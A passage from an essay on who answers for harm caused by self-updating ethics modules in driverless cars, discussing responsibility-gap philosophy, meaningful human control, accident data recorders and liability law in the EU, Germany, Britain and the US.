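A module that freely rewrites its ethical rules in service has no comparable route. It might become approvable if it could change only within limits that someone had tested in advance, along the lines of the AI Act's provision for planned changes. For a simple reward, the test need not cover every setting. Let $C$ be a policy's expected number of close passes, counted with the usual discount, and $R$ the rest of its reward. Policy A is best when the penalty for a close pass is $w_1$, and policy B is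 best at a higher penalty $w_2$. Then

$$R_A - w_1 C_A \ge R_B - w_1 C_B \quad\text{and}\quad R_B - w_2 C_B \ge R_A - w_2 C_A$$

Adding the two gives

$$(w_2 - w_1)(C_A - C_B) \ge 0$$

so raising the penalty never leads to more close passes. If the module may move the penalty anywhere between 3 and 6, an inspector can test it at 3 and know that the other settings are no worse in this respect.

The proof assumes that training finds the best policy each time and that the traffic stays the same. Real training may not find the best policy, and traffic can change the car's choice. In the cyclist example, a car with a penalty of 3 waits, because squeezing past scores 7 and waiting scores 7.3. The same car squeezes past in the busier city, where waiting scores only 5.9, so the lower limit on the penalty would have to be above 4.1 to keep it waiting there. The inspector would have to test the lowest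 penalty with the longest queue the car might meet.

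## Who answers for what a learned module does

When a hand-written ethics module makes a bad decision, an investigator can trace it to the person who wrote the rule. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn break this link, so that sometimes nobody is fairly to blame for the harm they do. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to act differently.
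2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual states what the machine will do, so the operator answers for how she uses it and the manufacturer answers if it does something else.
3. A machine that learns in operation changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control to deserve the blame.
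5. Society can't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

In one of his examples, a lift that uses reinforcement learning to adapt to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but could not have predicted that particular wait. A car that starts to squeeze past cyclists after moving to a busier city is a similar case with a worse outcome.

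### Predicting a harm without predicting the victim

Matthias describes reinforcement learning as learning that never stops, but this applies only to modules that keep updating. If a module is frozen, engineers can measure its behaviour before release even if they don't understand how it works.

Even when a module keeps updating, its manufacturer may be able to foresee a kind of harm without predicting the particular acts that cause it. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it can't guarantee that the machine won't make an error. But the exploring module squeezed past one cyclist in 26. If 100,000 cars with that module each met one cyclist a week, they would make about 3,800 close passes a week. The manufacturer could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable just because it couldn't say which cyclists would face it.

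The claim that society can't do without such machines is also doubtful for ethics modules. Matthias had in mind tasks such as planetary exploration and medical diagnosis. A manufacturer can follow new norms by releasing new frozen versions, so letting an ethics module rewrite itself on the road is a choice, and whoever makes that choice should be able to defend it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but he adds that there may have been no safe alternative. A frozen version is usually a safe alternative to an ethics module that keeps learning.

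### Careless makers and careful ones

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is to blame because she should have taken more care, even though she could not have predicted exactly what it would do. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only when everyone involved took reasonable care, and Königs argues that people who worry about such gaps have not specified when that condition is met. He also rejects the fear that a gap would encourage carelessness, because careless makers could still be blamed, sued for damages and punished.

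Suppose a manufacturer tests an updating module across its permitted range, publishes the results and releases it in stages. The module then injures a cyclist in a combination of conditions that nobody had thought to test. Perhaps no one deserves blame. But as the philosophers Simpson and Müller have pointed out, the same is true when a bridge collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that.

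Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the comparison with bridges is too simple, because engineers and courts know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but its meaning for a learning system is still disputed. They don't want engineers alone to decide what counts as reasonable care, and note that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence. If regulators published a standard of care for updating modules, a manufacturer that fell short of it would be easier to blame. A manufacturer that met it could point to a level of risk that the public had a chance to debate beforehand.

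Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that such a gap exists. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument, either responsibility traces back to a human being, which leaves no gap, or it doesn't, and the demand for someone to blame is mistaken. The cyclist may still want an explanation and a change to the software, even if she accepts that nobody deserves blame.

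*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people hold each other responsible despite constant gaps in knowledge and control, but objects that he does not clearly explain what justifies the practice. It takes its answer from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that holding people responsible helps them become more responsible. This is a reason to hold a manufacturer responsible even when its control was imperfect, if doing so makes it more careful with the next version.

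### More than blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is at least four gaps. The culpability gap, which Matthias described, arises when nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap arises if the engineers can't explain to the cyclist, or to each other, why the car passed so closely. A public accountability gap arises if the authority that approved the car can't explain its decision to citizens. The active responsibility gap arises before any accident, for example when engineers assume that protecting cyclists is another team's job. Learning systems can make all of these gaps worse, but a large organisation can produce them without any learning software.

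Closing one responsibility gap can leave the others open. An insurer can pay the cyclist's medical bills without anyone explaining what happened, and a rich company may treat such payments as a running cost. Compensation is still useful, and Königs notes that it may be fair to make people pay for harm they caused even if they don't deserve blame.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is blameless, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care.

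Kiener gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that crashes in fog. Its software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, and its owner has fitted efficient tyres with less grip. Neither the software error nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so both the software engineer and the owner have to answer for it. Testers, regulators and interface designers may have to answer for similar accidents.

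This gives the cyclist people to question, but it doesn't refute Matthias, because answering for a harm is different from deserving blame for it. In practice, she may hear from ten people who each did their best and each think somebody else's part mattered more. The law can make this less likely by naming one organisation that has to answer first.

### Meaningful human control

Designers can try to prevent these gaps before an accident happens. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control, which they developed for autonomous weapons and then applied to cars. Neither condition requires a person to steer or to approve every action.

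Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond, in a way that people can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. If a cyclist starts to wobble, for instance, the car should leave more room. Getting the right result by accident does not meet this condition. They mention an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but actually relied on snow in the background. A car might similarly leave plenty of room wherever there is a painted cycle lane, then pass too closely on a road without one.

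The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. If the engineers know the module's limits but think the taxi company answers for its behaviour, while the taxi company accepts responsibility but overestimates the module, nobody meets the condition.

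A frozen module can meet both conditions when the manufacturer releases it. Inspectors can test whether it responds to the cyclist or to the paint, and a manager who understands the results can sign for that version. But if the law later requires more room for cyclists, the module will not track that change until someone retrains it.

An updating module might respond to the new norm sooner, but the test results would apply to an earlier version, so nobody could show that it was tracking the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say in a footnote that systems able to reprogram themselves in this way may be incompatible with meaningful human control. Tracing is also difficult if nobody understands the version in use. A module that could change only within tested limits would have a better chance of staying under such control, because a manager could understand and take responsibility for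 the whole permitted range.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the relevant reasons may not favour a single action. A car could take account of everything that matters about a cyclist and a passenger in a hurry and still have two defensible choices. Someone then has to choose a policy and take responsibility for it. Meaningful control also doesn't make a system good. A manufacturer that knowingly reduced the room its cars gave cyclists to please passengers could meet both conditions for it and would clearly be to blame.

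### An injured cyclist

Suppose a driverless taxi passes a cyclist with 70 cm to spare. She wobbles, the taxi's mirror catches her handlebar, and she breaks her wrist. Three weeks earlier, the manufacturer had updated the ethics module in its cars. Passengers had complained about waiting behind cyclists, so the manufacturer used their ratings to cut the penalty for a close pass from 4 to 2.

| Who | What they decided | What they could have known | Record that would show it |
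|---|---|---|---|
| Reward designers | To cut the penalty | Squeezing past now scores 8, and waiting scores 7.3 | Reward settings, with dates and authors |
| Passengers | To give slow trips low ratings | Almost nothing about how the manufacturer would use the ratings | Original ratings and the questions asked |
| Survey staff | To ask only passengers | Cyclists had no say | Survey plan |
| Release manager | To approve the update | How often the new version made close passes in tests | Test report and signed approval |
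| Taxi operator | To keep the cars on narrow, busy roads | Any complaints and close calls since the update | Complaint and incident logs |
| Approval authority | To certify the vehicle and perhaps the update | What the manufacturer submitted and what its own tests showed | Application file and correspondence |

If the test report showed many more close passes and the release manager approved the update anyway, that was reckless. If nobody tested for close passes, approving the update was negligent. The reward designers share the blame if they never checked what their change would do. The passengers hardly deserve any, because they answered questions about comfort honestly. The authority's share depends heavily on whether the manufacturer described the update as a change to cyclists' safety or as an improvement in comfort.

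An investigator also has to establish whether the update made a difference, and can do so by running the old and new versions on the recorded situation. If the old version would have waited, the update probably led to the injury. If both would have squeezed past, something else caused it. Perhaps the camera placed the cyclist half a metre further from the car than she was, and the module made a reasonable decision based on false information.

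Suppose instead that nobody released an update and the module lowered the penalty to 2 by itself, in response to passengers' ratings. Nobody signed an approval for the change, so Matthias's argument looks more plausible. But somebody allowed the module to lower the penalty that far, or failed to set a minimum. Someone also decided to collect ratings only from passengers. These people controlled how the module could change, even though they didn't choose the final number.

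### What the black box would have to record

Most of the records in the table are company documents, but an investigator also needs data from the car. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) wrote that the box in a robot that interacts with people should store what the robot sensed (including compressed camera images and sound), the commands sent to its motors, and the high-level decisions made by its AI. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) presented a draft open standard for the box.

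*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder should log the internal states of the ethical reasoning just before an accident. It leaves open how often the recorder should store data, how long it should keep the data and how to protect people's privacy. Privacy matters for a car because its cameras film people it passes.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a recorder into the ethical layer of a real robot's control system. The layer uses explicit logical rules, so a person can read the log and follow how a belief about the surroundings led to an action. They argue that it is virtually impossible to extract such an explanation from a neural network. They also want outsiders to have access to such data, because vehicle companies have tended to restrict it to their own experts.

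A recorder for a learned module would therefore need to make up for the missing explanation. For the pass that injured the cyclist, it should store:

- the position and speed the software assigned to the cyclist, along with the raw sensor data;
- the actions the module considered and the score it gave each one;
- the exact version of the module, with the reward, risk limit or credences in force;
- whether the action was the module's preferred choice or a random experiment;
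- any intervention by a runtime monitor or a remote operator.

An investigator could then rerun the decision with small changes, such as lighter traffic or a cyclist half a metre to the left. The reruns would show which changes altered the decision, but they wouldn't reveal a reason in the human sense, because the module only learned to maximise its reward.

A frozen module is much easier to keep on record than one that keeps learning, because the manufacturer can store one copy and have each car record its version number. If every car keeps learning, each needs its own copies. A small network with 10 million weights takes up about 40 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Saving a daily copy from each of 100,000 cars would therefore produce 4 terabytes a day. That is affordable, but a daily copy would miss changes made an hour before a crash, so the car would also have to save the module whenever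 something goes wrong.

### Who pays in Europe

The law mostly avoids the philosophical problem by making someone pay without proof of blame. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

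The directive counts software as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update or continued learning substantially modifies the product, it counts as a new product from that date.

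The nearest legal equivalent to Matthias's argument is the "development risk" defence, which most EU countries allow. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is demanding because the manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. It also covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that continues to update its cars has to keep up with new knowledge.

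Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that its product is defective if it refuses. That gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records. But the directive covers only actual damage, including medically recognised psychological harm. A cyclist who is badly frightened by a passing car but otherwise unharmed has no claim, even though most of an ethics module's decisions concern ordinary passes like this one.

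In Germany, the injured cyclist would usually claim first from the vehicle's keeper, normally its owner or the company that runs it. The road traffic act makes the keeper liable, even without fault, for injuries caused by the vehicle's operation, except in cases of force majeure. It caps liability for deaths and injuries at 10 million euros per accident involving autonomous driving, twice the usual amount. The keeper's insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The act also requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off remotely, and it requires the keeper to store data on accidents and near-accidents, including the software version.

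In Great Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim from whoever was responsible. If the accident happened because the policyholder failed to install an update that they knew was critical to safety, the insurer may be able to recover the money from them, but it must still pay anyone else who was hurt. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act also makes it a crime to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold safety information from them. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

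A person injured on the ground by a pilotless aircraft may have an even simpler claim. German and British aviation law already make the aircraft's keeper or owner liable for such injuries without proof of negligence. If the cargo aircraft that lost power hit the person walking in the field, that person's family would not have to show that the module's decision was a bad one.

### Lawsuits and recalls in the United States

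The United States has no federal liability law for driverless cars, so the rules vary by state. An injured cyclist can generally argue that a company was negligent or that the vehicle's design was defective. In many states, she can support a design claim by showing that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. In the invented case, the previous version of the module would be an obvious alternative, because it was already running in the same cars and would have waited. Traffic fines are harder to apply without a driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

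At the federal level, NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 such violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. Nothing in the case suggests that a separate ethics module made the decisions, but it shows how responsibility can work when a fleet runs identifiable software versions. The regulator could treat the fault as one defect in thousands of cars, Waymo had to correct it in all of them, and outsiders could check whether an update had worked.

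A jury can also divide responsibility between a person and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned two thirds of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash to the driver of a Tesla and one third to the company. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone while the car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. This case also concerned driving software, not an ethics module, and the driver was supposed to be watching the road. If a car had no driver, a jury would have to assign the driver's share to one or more of the companies involved.

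Access to data was a major issue in the Miami trial. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. An expert they hired recovered the material from the car's computer, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. If the car had also been running a module that kept changing, the expert would have needed a copy of the module from the time of the crash.
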